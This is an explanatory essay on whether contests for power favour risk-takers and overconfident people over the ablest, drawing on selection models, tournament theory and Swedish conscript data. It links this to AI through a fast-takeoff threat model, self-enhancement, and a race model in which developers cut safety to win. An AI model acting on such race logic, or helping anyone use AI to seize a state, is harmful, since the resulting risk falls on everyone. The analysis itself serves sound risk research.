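# Whether Power Selects for Ambition and Recklessness as Strongly as for Intelligence, and What Follows for Control of Advanced AI

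## What it means for power to select for a trait

Power selects for a trait when the process of gaining power makes people with that trait more common among those who hold power than among those who could have held it. Few people become prime ministers, generals or chief executives, and most who do have come through contests that others lost or never entered. Economists, political scientists and psychologists study which traits those contests favour, including intelligence, ambition, willingness to take risks, and less attractive traits such as narcissism. The traits favoured affect how well rulers are likely to rule. The subject also matters for artificial intelligence (AI), because much thinking about very capable machines assumes that intelligence brings power.

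### Intelligence and power

That assumption is close to a common definition of intelligence. In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) combined the features shared by about 70 definitions into one: an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) ranks this wording among the closest to a consensus. The definition covers non-human agents as well as people.

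In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recounts a conversation in which someone defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals and applied that definition to politicians. By that definition, Donald Trump should be the most intelligent person in the world, with Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin close behind, and Joseph Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. Patel grants that the living three are competent and clever, but he thinks the result shows that the definition makes intelligence another word for power. If intelligence means skill with abstract concepts instead, he says, the most powerful people are not the most intelligent. He suspects that extreme power correlates even more weakly with this skill than with height, though he offers no test scores for either claim. He thinks power comes from authority and trust,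 so a president can do a great deal because hundreds of millions of people regard the government as legitimate.

Lucas Klein, a reader, replied to Patel's essay in a comment that Patel liked. Klein asks whether Trump would get more of what he wants with 10 more IQ points, and whether a person with an IQ of 70 could become president. He argues that power can depend heavily on intelligence without selecting for it alone, because charisma, desire for power and tolerance of risk also matter.

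A statistical argument supports Klein. *Why the tails come apart*, an essay on why the richest people are not the cleverest, uses a toy model in which wealth depends equally on two unrelated traits, intelligence and conscientiousness. One standard deviation (SD), the usual measure of spread in a population, equals 15 points on most IQ scales. If a population has ten people who are 4 SDs above average in intelligence, probably none of them is also 2 SDs above average in conscientiousness. The same population has around 500 people at 3 SDs in intelligence, and about eleven of those should reach 2 SDs in conscientiousness. Each of those eleven has a total of 5 SDs across the two traits, compared with a typical total of 4 in the more intelligent group. So the richest person is probably not the most intelligent, even though intelligence explains half of wealth in this model and more of it always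 helps.

The same arithmetic applies to rulers. Suppose, for illustration, that rulers are the top millionth of a population on some sum of useful traits and luck. They would average almost 5 SDs above the mean on that sum. If intelligence correlates with the sum at 0.3, their average intelligence would be about 1.5 SDs above the mean, or an IQ of roughly 122, which about one adult in fifteen reaches. If the correlation is 0.7, their average IQ would be near 152. Both averages are below the highest scores in the population, so we can infer almost nothing about how strongly power selects for intelligence just from the absence of rulers at the top of the scale.

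The definition also doesn't fit the use Patel's acquaintance made of it. Legg and Hutter define an ability across many environments, whereas holding power is one outcome in one environment. A physicist who never wanted office has not failed at any goal by lacking it. Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* goes further, arguing that intelligence supplies the means to a goal but no drive to dominate. It also claims, without giving evidence, that people who seek power "are rarely the smartest among us". That claim is about who wants power, which is a separate question from who gets it.

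### Four stages

Power selects for a trait when people who have it want power more often, win it more often, or keep it longer. A trait can also become common among the powerful because holding power causes people to develop it, but that is not selection.

Selection begins when people decide whether to seek power, before any voter or board chooses among them. *Progress and Perspectives in the Study of Political Selection* (Dal Bó and Finan, 2018) sets out a model in which potential candidates know their own quality and weigh their chance of winning against what they would give up to run. If everyone would give up the same amount, the better candidates run because they are more likely to win. If better candidates would give up much more, as when competent people must leave high salaries, the weaker ones run. The evidence the paper reviews fits a mixture of the two. Higher official pay tends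 to improve the pool of applicants, while more opportunity for graft tends to worsen it.

Winning power depends on what the people choosing a leader are looking for. *Risk-taking influences perceived dominance, prestige, and leadership endorsement in Japanese adults* reports an experiment in which participants preferred risk-takers as leaders when their group competed with another (an average endorsement of 4.52, against 3.09 for people who avoided risk). When the groups cooperated, participants preferred people who avoided risk (4.65, against 3.49 for risk-takers). Whether a route to power selects for or against risk tolerance may therefore change from one decade to the next.

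Keeping power can require still other qualities. *Differential Behavioral Pathways Linking Personality to Leadership Emergence and Effectiveness in Groups* separates becoming influential in a group from performing well as its leader, and ties extraversion more closely to becoming influential. The stages also affect each other. In the model in *The determinants of political selection* (Peralta and van Ypersele, 2024), good performance in office signals quality to voters and makes re-election more likely, and the prospect of a second term makes running more attractive to good candidates.

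Attraction-selection-attrition theory, from organisational psychology, is a similar scheme. It holds that people in a firm become more alike because of who applies, who gets in and who stays. *Do the People Make the Place?* (Van Iddekinge, Harrison and colleagues, 2025) found 321 studies that built hypotheses on the theory, but only 77 of them tested any part of it, and only one published study directly tested its central prediction of growing similarity. Dividing the route to power into stages likewise helps to sort evidence but is not itself evidence that power selects for a trait.

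Gaining power may also change a person's traits. In *Longitudinal Bidirectional Associations between Personality and Becoming a Leader*, Asselmann, Holst and Specht (2022) followed people in a German household survey and found that future leaders were more willing to take risks years before they took the post. Their willingness rose further as the post approached, then fell once they held it. Their conscientiousness also fell after the promotion. *Can becoming a leader change your personality?*, which compares promoted employees with matched colleagues who were not promoted, instead reports a small rise in conscientiousness. The studies therefore disagree about the direction of the effect, even though psychologists measure conscientiousness routinely.

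### The traits

Intelligence here means the cognitive ability that intelligence tests measure. Ambition is a persistent desire for rank, success or power, and it shows in what a person seeks and gives up to get them. Risk tolerance is willingness to accept a wider range of possible outcomes, good and bad. Overconfidence is overestimating one's ability, one's chances or the precision of one's knowledge. Recklessness is taking risks that the available evidence does not justify, or that expose others to harm without their consent.

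These traits usually occur together, so an invented case may help separate them. An engineer leaves a secure job to found a company with her $200,000 in savings. One in five firms like hers succeeds, and success would make her share worth $2 million. Her skill in solving the technical problem is intelligence. Her willingness to give up her salary and years of evenings to run her own company is a sign of ambition. She knows the odds, the bet is worth $400,000 on average, and she can live with losing, so staking her savings shows risk tolerance, not recklessness. If she believed her chance was one in two only because the company was hers, she would be overconfident.

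Three years later the savings are gone. She keeps the company going with her customers' deposits, at the same odds, and does not tell them. This is reckless even if her estimate is right and the company succeeds, because the customers bear a risk they never agreed to. Investors who knew the odds when they bought shares would have agreed to it. It would also have been reckless to stake her own savings if the chance of success had been one in twenty, because the expected payout would have been half of what she put in.

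A risk-tolerant founder and an overconfident one can look identical from outside, since both put in the money. But learning the accurate odds may stop the overconfident founder, while it won't change the risk-tolerant founder's decision.

Research on leaders also uses the terms "noncognitive ability" and "dark traits". Swedish military psychologists rated conscripts on maturity, energy, intensity and emotional stability, and economists call this rating noncognitive ability. Psychologists use "dark traits" for narcissism (self-importance and a need for admiration), psychopathy (callousness and weak restraint), Machiavellianism (cold manipulation) and sadism (pleasure in others' pain). Each varies in degree from person to person.

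### How to measure the strength of selection

The simplest measure of selection is the gap between office-holders and a comparison group, in standard deviations (SDs). If legislators average 112 on an IQ scale with an SD of 15, and all adults average 100, the gap is 12 divided by 15, or 0.8 SD. A gap in SDs has no units, so we can compare a gap in test scores with a gap in answers to a question about risk.

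How strongly power appears to select for a trait depends heavily on the comparison group. In an invented example, elected legislators average 0.8 SD above all adults in both cognitive ability and risk tolerance.

| Comparison group | Group's ability | Group's risk tolerance | Legislators' lead in ability | Legislators' lead in risk tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 0 | 0 | +0.8 | +0.8 |
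| University-educated professionals | +0.7 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.7 |
| Candidates who lost | +0.9 | +0.6 | −0.1 | +0.2 |

When legislators are compared with all adults, power selects equally for intelligence and risk tolerance. When they are compared with professionals, it selects seven times as strongly for risk tolerance as for intelligence. Legislators are also slightly less intelligent than losing candidates. All three rows are correct. The comparison with all adults describes how rulers differ from the ruled, and the comparison with losing candidates isolates the effect of winning the election. If nearly all legislators come from the professions, professionals are the closest match to the people who could have held office, and much of the difference in intelligence between legislators and all adults arose from selection at university entry.

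A gap in a trait is not enough to establish that people gained power because of it. The philosopher Elliott Sober gives the example of a sieve with round holes and a batch of marbles in which all the round ones are red. Only red marbles fall through, but the sieve sorts by shape. *Does teleology hang on in Venice* quotes his slogan, from his 1984 book *The Nature of Selection*, that "selection of" does not imply "selection for". Suppose ambition and intelligence correlate at 0.3 and a party promotes people on ambition alone. If its leaders average 1 SD above the mean in ambition, they will average 0.3 SD above it in intelligence, even though the party did not select for intelligence.

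Researchers deal with this by fitting a statistical model that predicts who rises from all the measured traits at once. A trait's weight is how much one more SD of it changes a person's chances when the other measured traits stay equal. In the party above, ambition would get all the weight and intelligence none. But researchers can only hold equal what someone has measured. If family wealth raises both test scores and the chance of office, and the data lack family wealth, the model will give intelligence weight that belongs to wealth. A randomised experiment would settle the matter, but as Dal Bó and Finan remark, nobody is randomly assigned to become a politician.

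### Sources of error

Many studies measure people after they have risen to power, so they can't separate selection from the effect of power. If leaders grow more cautious once in power, as the German panel suggests, a survey of sitting leaders will understate how strongly selection favored risk tolerance. Age differences also distort comparisons between leaders and the public, who are rarely the same age. *Risk-Taking Propensity Changes, Especially in Young Adulthood and in Older Age*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, treats willingness to take risks as a facet of personality that changes over a lifetime. *Are CEOs Born Leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2014) avoids the problem by using Swedish data from tests that future chief executives took at 18.

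Tests and self-reports are hard to compare, because scoring well on a reasoning test takes ability, while anyone can claim to be bold. People who have succeeded may also remember their luck as daring. The problem is worst for ambition and the dark traits, because researchers often have little besides questionnaires to measure them with.

Data on power mostly leave out the people who failed to get it. Dal Bó and Finan note that researchers typically know little more about losing candidates than their names. This is a serious problem for studying risk-taking. If 50 of 1,000 gamblers and 10 of 1,000 cautious people reached the top, five in six leaders would be gamblers. Selection for gambling would be real and strong, but 95 per cent of the gamblers would have failed, and a study of leaders alone would leave them out. Such a study can also produce false relations between traits. Where entry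 depends on a combined total, people who got in with less of one trait needed more of another, so two traits that are unrelated in the population can be negatively correlated among the powerful. Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox. A comment under *Why the tails come apart* gives the example of schools that admit students on their total score, where mathematical and verbal scores correlate negatively among those admitted.

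Unreliable measures make a gap between groups look smaller than it is. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than noise, and the observed gap is the true gap multiplied by the square root of the reliability. If the true gap is 0.8 SD in both intelligence and risk tolerance, a good ability test with a reliability of 0.9 will show a gap of 0.76, while a single survey question about risk with a reliability of 0.5 will show 0.57. Comparing the two results would wrongly suggest that power selects more strongly for intelligence. This error favours intelligence in nearly every comparison because intelligence tests are more reliable.

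### Why the question matters for AI

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei writes that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and doubts whether its political systems are mature enough to wield it. Who would wield it depends partly on the speed and shape of the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff might end in concentrated control, where one person or a small group decides how the most capable AI is built and used. They might reach that position by lawfully leading a company or by using AI to take over a state. Either way, they would have come through the filters described above. If those filters favour risk tolerance and ambition much more than judgement, the people making the decisions with the widest consequences would be unusually willing to take risks that everyone would bear.

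Self-enhancement could strengthen such a filter. A person or machine that enhances itself raises its own abilities, and each gain can help produce the next. The people who mind the risks least may enhance themselves first, which would give them a competitive advantage over everyone else.

Developers and customers select the traits of AI systems. Patel argues that training AI on valuable tasks such as coding has no strong connection with power. He expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else through ordinary commerce, rather than a single system to outthink humanity. Klein accepts that collectives would be competing but does not find this reassuring. He replies that a single AI is already a collective because it can copy itself and transfer its memories, and that AI systems can communicate far more easily with one another than with people.

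## Mathematical models of contests that favour risk-takers

A contest for few places tends to favour people whose results vary widely, even if those results are no better on average. Economists and organisation theorists have worked out when this happens and when ability wins instead. We can use their models to identify the kinds of contest in which we should expect rulers to be risk-takers, but not to establish that real rulers are.

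### Why a high bar rewards variance

This example uses three invented types of candidate. Each candidate gets one result, which combines ability and luck, and each type's results follow a bell curve. Cautious candidates average 0 with a standard deviation (SD) of 1. Bold candidates also average 0, but their SD is 2 because they choose ventures that go either very well or very badly. Able candidates average 1 and are as careful as the cautious ones, with an SD of 1. Everyone whose result is above a bar wins a place. The last two columns of the table assume that equal numbers of each type compete.

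| Bar | Cautious who pass | Bold who pass | Able who pass | Bold share of winners | Able share of winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 84.1% | 69.1% | 97.7% | 28% | 39% |
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 84.1% | 27% | 46% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 30.9% | 50.0% | 32% | 52% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 15.9% | 47% | 47% |
| 3 | 0.14% | 6.7% | 2.3% | 73% | 25% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 2.3% | 0.14% | 94% | 6% |

Suppose a bold candidate's results have twice the usual spread, while an able candidate's average is one standard deviation higher than usual. The two are equally likely to pass a threshold set 2 standard deviations above the ordinary candidate's average. At higher thresholds the bold candidate is more likely to pass, and at 3 standard deviations is almost three times as likely.

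This happens because greater ability shortens the distance to the bar by a fixed amount, while a wider spread divides the whole distance, which helps more as the bar rises. To pass a bar of 3, an able candidate must score 2 of her own standard deviations above her average, while a bold candidate needs only 1.5 of his. In general, if able candidates lead by d on average and bold candidates have s times the spread, bold candidates are more likely to pass any bar higher than d × s/(s − 1).

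That formula limits the argument. If bold candidates' results vary only 20 per cent more widely than other people's, the crossing point for a full SD of ability rises from 2 to 6, a bar that about one able candidate in 3.5 million would pass. But intelligence is only one contributor to results. If one more SD of intelligence raises a candidate's average result by just 0.3, doubling the spread improves the chance of success more than the extra intelligence does for any bar above 0.6, and widening the spread by 20 per cent does so for any bar above 1.8. Only data can settle how much an extra SD of risk tolerance widens a real person's results.

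Making the contest harder at first raises the share of able candidates among those who succeed, then lowers it below their share of entrants. Able candidates are a third of entrants, 52 per cent of those who clear a bar of 1, and 25 per cent of those who clear a bar of 3.

Ability still helps people who take risks. A candidate who is both able and bold has a 15.9 per cent chance of passing a bar of 3, which is 2.4 times the chance of a bold candidate of average ability. Among careful candidates, though, the same advantage in ability multiplies the chance of passing by 17. A very selective contest in which many people gamble should therefore produce winners who are somewhat abler than average and much bolder.

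Adding rivals has the same effect as raising the bar. Suppose a bold manager and nine careful ones of the same ability compete for one post, with the spreads used above. The bold manager gets the best result about 24 per cent of the time, and each rival 8.5 per cent. With 99 careful rivals, he wins 11 per cent of the time, twelve times as often as any one of them. In 1991 the organisation theorist James March reached the general result, which Liu and Tsay (2023) explain in *A normative theory of luck*. As the number of competing firms approaches infinity, the top performer is likely to be the firm with the highest variance, whatever its average.

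Liu and Tsay also describe a 1977 model of March's in which each round of promotion removes the least skilled people, so the survivors become more alike in skill. March's data on Wisconsin school superintendents largely fitted the model, since the chances of promotion and dismissal did not vary from one individual to another. If the early stages of a career filter mainly for ability, through examinations and degrees, the later stages have little difference in ability left to select on, though differences in boldness would remain.

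### When candidates choose their risks

Boldness was a fixed trait in that example, but candidates can often choose how much risk to take. *Risk Taking in Selection Contests* (Hvide and Kristiansen, 2000) models this choice. A firm wants to promote a strong candidate but sees only who ranks first. Each candidate knows whether she is strong or weak, how many rivals she has and what share of the pool is strong, but not which rivals are strong.

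Output has four possible levels. A weak candidate who plays safe always reaches the second-lowest level, and a strong candidate who plays safe always reaches the second-highest. Either can gamble instead, which leads to the top or bottom level, and strong candidates' gambles succeed more often. Each candidate picks the option that gives the best chance of finishing first, given what the others do.

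In their example, gambles succeed 20 per cent of the time for weak candidates and 25 per cent for strong ones. Two candidates come from a pool that is half strong, and both types play safe. A weak candidate who plays safe is certain to lose to a strong rival, but half the time her rival is also weak, and she wins half of those contests. Playing safe therefore gives her a 25 per cent chance of winning, compared with 20 per cent if she gambles. The firm gets a strong candidate whenever at least one is present, which is 75 per cent of the time.

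With a third candidate, a weak candidate who plays safe can win only if both rivals are weak, and then only a third of the time, so her chance falls to about 8 per cent. Gambling still gives her a 20 per cent chance, so weak candidates gamble while strong ones continue to play safe. The firm's chance of getting a strong candidate falls from 75 per cent to 66.5 per cent. (Hvide and Kristiansen print 48.5 per cent, apparently because they count only two of the three ways a mixed group can arise, but the chance falls either way.) With an unlimited number of candidates, everyone gambles, and the firm's chance is 55.6 per cent, not much above the share of strong candidates in the pool.

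A better pool of candidates can have the same effect. In the contest between two people, weak candidates start to gamble once more than 60 per cent of the pool is strong. At that point, the firm's chance of promoting a strong candidate drops from 84 to 74 per cent.

Hvide and Kristiansen distinguish two effects of having more or better candidates. If nobody changes strategy, a strong candidate is more likely to be available. But tougher competition also leads people to take more risk, so finishing first reveals less about ability. Either effect can be larger, so competition can worsen selection but does not always. Simulations with bell-curve outputs and three levels of ability gave the same results, because candidates of middling ability switched to gambling when strong rivals became more common. The journal version, *Risk taking in selection contests* (2003), keeps both main conclusions.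 In another version of the model, candidates could widen the spread of their output without limit or penalty, and the weak candidates did so, which turned the contest into a lottery.

Everyone in this model is equally willing to gamble, so the winners' risk-taking comes from the contest and not from their character. Real people differ in their willingness to gamble, and those who dislike it would play safe even when gambling would improve their chances, so they would lose more often. Hvide and Kristiansen cite a model by Dekel and Scotchmer (1999) in which attitude to risk is a trait that children inherit from their parents. A winner-takes-all contest decides who has children, and the population evolves towards liking risk.

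### Why the most successful may not be the ablest

Luck can spread results as widely as deliberate risk-taking can. Denrell and Liu (2012), in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*, argue that the very highest performers may be less able, on average, than those just below them. In the model, as Liu and Tsay explain it, a person's results depend on merit and on how strongly early success feeds later success, as when an already popular song gets more listeners. People differ less in merit than in the strength of this feedback, so the highest results go mainly to people who had early luck and strong feedback. *Top performance and strategic opportunities*, Denrell's summary of his own research, reports that expected skill is highest among firms with moderately high performance.

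In an invented example, skill has an average of 0 and a standard deviation (SD) of 1. Half of all people work in steady fields, where luck adds an SD of 1 to their results, and half work in volatile fields, where luck adds an SD of 5. We see each person's result but not their field. Expected skill is 0.63 for someone with a result of 2.5, but only 0.22 for someone with a result of 5. A result of 5 is so rare in steady fields that it almost certainly came from a volatile one, where results depend mostly on luck.

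Liu and Tsay report a similar pattern among 8,297 acts in the American music charts from 1980 to 2008. Acts with a top 20 hit could expect their next single to reach no higher than 40 to 45 on average. Acts that had reached places 22 to 30 had the best predicted next single.

Whether luck or risk-taking produced the spread matters for the study of power. If it was luck, the person at the top is less able than she looks but no more reckless than anyone else. If it was risk-taking, she is probably bolder too. One successful career rarely shows which it was, though Denrell's summary describes a case where extreme success does suggest boldness. Forecasters who correctly predict an extreme event, such as a financial crisis, tend to be those who often make bold predictions, and such people tend to overreact to weak signals. A politician who wins a following by having predicted a crisis may therefore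 have worse foresight than one who missed it.

### Why contests can favour overconfidence

An overconfident person may take large risks while believing they are small. In the model in Goel and Thakor (2008), *Overconfidence, CEO selection, and corporate governance*, an overconfident manager sometimes makes investments that destroy value, yet is more likely than a rational manager to become chief executive, even when the board is trying to maximise the firm's value. The variance argument explains how a competent board could promote such a manager. A manager who underestimates risks will choose riskier projects, and if the board judges ability by results, the best results will often be his. *Risk taking and effort provision in tournaments with overconfident players* (2025) points out that such promotions are tournaments in the economists' sense, because the reward depends on performance relative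 to others.

The board may also benefit from choosing an overconfident chief executive. Goel and Thakor find that if a chief executive is risk-averse, some overconfidence raises the firm's value, but too much lowers it. Overconfident chief executives also spend too little on gathering information. The board in the model dismisses both extremely overconfident and extremely diffident chief executives, so selection favours moderate overconfidence. Testing whether real executives are overconfident requires surveys and company records.

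Bold people do no better on average in the variance argument, but *The Evolution of Overconfidence* (Johnson and Fowler, 2009) describes conditions in which overconfident people do better on average. In its model, two individuals can each claim or leave a resource worth r. If only one claims it, she gets it without a fight. If both claim it, they fight, each loses c, and the stronger one takes the resource. Each claims the resource if she thinks she is stronger, but she judges her rival's strength with a random error. An overconfident individual also overrates her own strength by a fixed amount. Strategies that do well become more common through survival or imitation.

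Overconfidence helps people by leading them to claim things that stronger but hesitant rivals leave alone, and by keeping them from walking away from contests they would win. But it also gets them into fights, some of which they lose. As a rough calculation, suppose two rivals are equally strong and one of them claims a prize half the time. If the other claims it, he gets its full value, r, when she holds back, and an average of r/2 − c when she doesn't, where c is the harm each suffers in a fight. His average gain from claiming is 0.75r − 0.5c, which is positive if r is more than two-thirds of c.

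In Johnson and Fowler's simulations, where errors follow a bell curve, the population becomes overconfident when r/c is above about 0.7 and underconfident when it is below. Accurate self-assessment is stable only at exactly that threshold. They also solved a simpler version in which all errors have the same size. In that version, overconfidence is certain to take over only when r/c is above 1.5. When r/c is between one-third and 1.5, overconfident and underconfident individuals can coexist, or a population with accurate beliefs can survive if the errors are small. Below one-third, a population of underconfident individuals is stable.

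Which bias a contest favours therefore depends on the size of the prize relative to the harm from competing. Someone who loses an election can usually return to work, while someone who fails in a coup may die, so elections should favour overconfidence more strongly than coups when the office is equally valuable. Overconfidence also does better when conflict does less harm to the winner. If the winner suffers only a fifth as much harm as the loser, the threshold in the simulations falls from 0.7 to 0.45.

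The best amount of bias grows with uncertainty about rivals. Johnson and Fowler therefore expect overconfidence to be especially common around new technologies and untested leaders, if the prize is large enough. In their model, contestants are indifferent to risk and do not deceive their rivals. Overconfidence would have an additional advantage if it also impressed voters or investors.

### A model of the race to build AI

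*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI then succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise there is a disaster.

Suppose team A has a capability of 0.6 and a safety level of 0.9, and team B has a capability of 0.4 and a safety level of 0.5. Subtracting safety from capability gives A a score of −0.3 and B a score of −0.1. B wins although it is less capable, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent instead of the 10 per cent it would have been if A had won. If the capabilities were 6 and 4, A would win by 5.1 to 3.5. The less capable team wins only if the gap in safety is larger than the gap in capability.

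The teams in this example differ in caution, but Armstrong and colleagues assume that all have the same preferences. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At an enmity of 0, a team does not care who succeeds, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. If μ is large, capability matters much more than cutting corners. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own safety level.

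A slight cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning, but also the chance of disaster in cases where it would have won anyway. If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, these effects balance at a safety level of μ/(en), where μ is the importance of capability, e is the enmity between teams and n is the number of teams. If μ/(en) is above 1, every team chooses complete safety. Disaster therefore becomes more likely with more teams or more enmity, and less likely when capability matters more.

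The next table applies the paper's formulas to a maximum capability of 2, and gives the chance of disaster.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own capability | Every team knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information increases the danger because teams can use it to judge when cutting safety is worthwhile. A team that knows only its own capability takes more risk if it is weak, much as weak candidates gamble in Hvide and Kristiansen's contest. If all capabilities are public, the leader cuts safety when the second team is close behind. Teams are always safest when they know no team's capability, including their own, but when capability matters little and enmity is low, knowing every team's capability can be safer than each team knowing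 only its own. Extra teams generally increase the danger, but they reduce it if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal, because the winner is less likely to be weak.

In all three cases the most capable team wins. Weaker teams may cut safety further, but never by enough to overtake the leader. The model therefore shows how a race can make every team reckless even if all care equally about avoiding disaster, but as solved it does not select for reckless teams.

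Selection for recklessness appears once teams differ in caution. Armstrong and colleagues mention unequal enmity as a possible refinement but do not work it out. For a simple illustration, let one team always choose a safety level of 0.9 and another always choose 0.5. If capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1, the less careful team wins 82 per cent of races and the overall chance of disaster is 43 per cent. If they fall between 0 and 10, it wins 54 per cent and the chance of disaster is 32 per cent. Recklessness nearly decides the race when teams are close in capability and makes little difference when they are far apart. (The unilateralist's curse is a related problem, in which any one of several actors can go ahead alone and the most optimistic one does.)

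Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between teams, encouraging them to merge and favouring research approaches in which skimping on safety gives a team little advantage. Their conclusions depend on the assumption that the first AI is decisive, so a more careful team could not catch up in a second race.

### When contests stop favouring risk-takers

A low bar removes the advantage of a wide spread. In the example with three types, bold candidates pass a bar of −1 less often than cautious ones, because a wide spread also produces more bad results. Likewise, people who can choose their risks do best by playing safe if their average is already above the bar. *Lowering the bar and limiting the field* (2020) describes the trade-off for selectors. A higher bar or a larger field filters out mediocre candidates but also gives people, especially the weaker ones, more reason to gamble.

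One response is to set a moderate bar and choose by lot among those who pass. In the example, picking at random from everyone above 1 yields an able candidate 52 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for those above 3. Liu and Tsay also suggest random allocation as a remedy for mistaking luck for skill. But a country has only one head of government, so without a lottery the bar for that post is bound to be high.

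Repeated tests favour ability if luck changes from one test to the next. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017), in *When More Selection Is Worse*, simulated 50 firms, each with high or low skill, and replaced the worst-performing tenth in every period. In one version, each firm drew its luck once, on entry, from a distribution in which extreme values are common. The share of skilled firms rose at first and then fell back almost to its initial 50 per cent, because only extremely lucky firms survived for long. When firms drew new luck every period from the same distribution, the share of skilled firms kept rising because each period was a separate test of skill.

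The same is true of the three types of candidate. If selectors average nine independent results for each candidate and take the best 3 per cent, able candidates fill about 85 per cent of the places, compared with only 25 per cent if selectors use a single result. A career of many separate tests should therefore select for ability far better than a career built on one enormous early win.

The possibility of ruin can reverse the advantage of boldness. Suppose each candidate has ten attempts and needs one result above 3. About half of the bold candidates succeed, compared with 21 per cent of the able ones. If any result below −2 during the ten attempts also ends a career, only 10 per cent of the bold succeed, compared with 20 per cent of the able. Denrell and colleagues cite earlier models with a similar outcome, in which selection works against practices with highly variable results even if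 their average is high.

This protection fails if risk-takers don't bear their own losses. A founder who can always raise money for another company can still make all ten attempts, and so can a bank that can count on a rescue. In the AI race model, a disaster harms every team, so it cannot remove the reckless and leave the careful to compete in a later round. Repeated rounds of self-enhancement would raise the same issue, because a risk of ruin in each round selects against the boldest only if their ruin doesn't also ruin the others.

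Selectors who can see how much risk a candidate took can allow for it. Suppose a candidate's result is ability plus luck. Ability has an average of 0 and an SD of 1, and luck has an SD of 1 for careful candidates and 2 for bold ones. The best estimate of ability is half of a careful candidate's result but only a fifth of a bold candidate's. A careful candidate who scores 3 therefore has an estimated ability of 1.5, and a bold candidate would need to score 7.5 for the same estimate. If selectors accept anyone who scores above 3, 9 per cent of bold candidates and 1.7 per cent of careful ones pass. If they instead require an estimated ability above 1.5, 1.7 per cent of careful candidates still pass, but only 0.04 per cent of bold ones do.

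A firm can choose better if it sees candidates' output and not just their ranking. In Hvide and Kristiansen's example with three candidates, only weak candidates gamble, so anyone who reaches the top level of output must be weak, and the firm would do better to promote someone from the level below. But Hvide and Kristiansen note that under such schemes contestants can throw away part of their output to land on the winning level. A fund manager, for instance, could inflate trading costs.

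Selectors may also knowingly prefer risk-takers. In Goel and Thakor's model, the board deliberately promotes overconfident managers, and participants in the Japanese experiment on leadership preferred risk-takers when their group was competing with another. In those cases, better information about a candidate's boldness would strengthen selection for it.

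## Test scores of politicians and chief executives

Sweden's military tested almost every young man in the country for decades, and economists have used the results to find out how able politicians and chief executives were before they had any power. Both groups had scored well above average in cognitive ability and at least as well in noncognitive ability, the military psychologists' rating of personality. But thousands of men with better overall scores never became chief executives.

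### Why testing at 18 helps

The examination took two days. Conscripts sat a written test of reasoning, vocabulary, spatial ability and technical understanding, and a psychologist interviewed them. Each result ranged from 1 to 9, with an average of 5 and steps of about half a standard deviation. Better results led to more rewarding military postings, so conscripts had a reason to try.

*Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) matched these test results to records of everyone who stood for the national parliament or a municipal council between 1982 and 2010. Its test data cover men born from 1951 to 1980, about 90 per cent of whom enlisted. Adams and colleagues used data on 1.3 million men born from 1951 to 1978, about 26,000 of whom ran a company at some point between 2004 and 2010.

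The men took the tests at 18, before holding power could have affected their scores. Most took them in the year they finished school, so university can't have raised their scores either. Because nearly all men took the tests, the data include men who lost elections, missed promotions or never wanted power. A gap between future mayors and other men is therefore evidence of selection, although family wealth may account for part of the gap.

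### Politicians

The table shows the average score for each rank of politician and its gap from the male population average in standard deviations. The gaps for council candidates, councillors and members of parliament in leadership positions are calculated from the published averages.

| Group | Cognitive score | Gap | Leadership score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male population | 5.1 | – | 5.3 | – |
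| Council candidates who lost | 5.6 | 0.26 | 5.6 | 0.18 |
| Elected councillors | 6.0 | 0.47 | 5.9 | 0.35 |
| Mayors | 6.4 | 0.68 | 6.5 | 0.70 |
| Members of parliament | 6.7 | 0.84 | 6.8 | 0.88 |

Mayors scored about 10 IQ points above the average man, and members of parliament nearly 13. Selection for both cognitive ability and leadership was stronger at higher ranks. Losing candidates were already above average, and the councillors who beat them scored about 0.2 standard deviations higher than they did on both measures.

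The leadership score is a psychologist's rating of a conscript's suitability for command, and it draws on the same qualities as noncognitive ability. Only men who scored 5 or more on the cognitive test received a leadership score, so the 0.70 SD gap is between mayors and men of at least average cognitive ability. The gap between mayors and all men is probably larger, because leadership and cognitive scores are positively correlated and a smaller share of mayors than of other men fell below the cut-off.

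Family advantage explains only part of these results. Dal Bó and colleagues compared elected politicians with their siblings, who grew up in the same homes. The gap in cognitive scores between politicians and their siblings was 70 per cent as large as the gap between politicians and the general population, and the gap in leadership scores was 78 per cent as large. Politicians' fathers had also earned about as much as other men of their generation, although the fathers of members of parliament had earned somewhat more.

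Swedish parties do much of the selecting, because voters mostly choose between party lists and seats nearly always go to candidates in list order. Candidates at the top of a list scored higher on average than those at any lower rank, and this pattern was stronger in municipalities with close elections. Where mayors earned 1 SD more relative to local incomes, the top candidates also scored 0.19 SD higher in cognitive ability and 0.28 SD higher in leadership. But councillors were well above average even in parties with almost no chance of appointing a mayor. Dal Bó and colleagues infer that many able people enter politics because they care about it, though they did not measure motivation.

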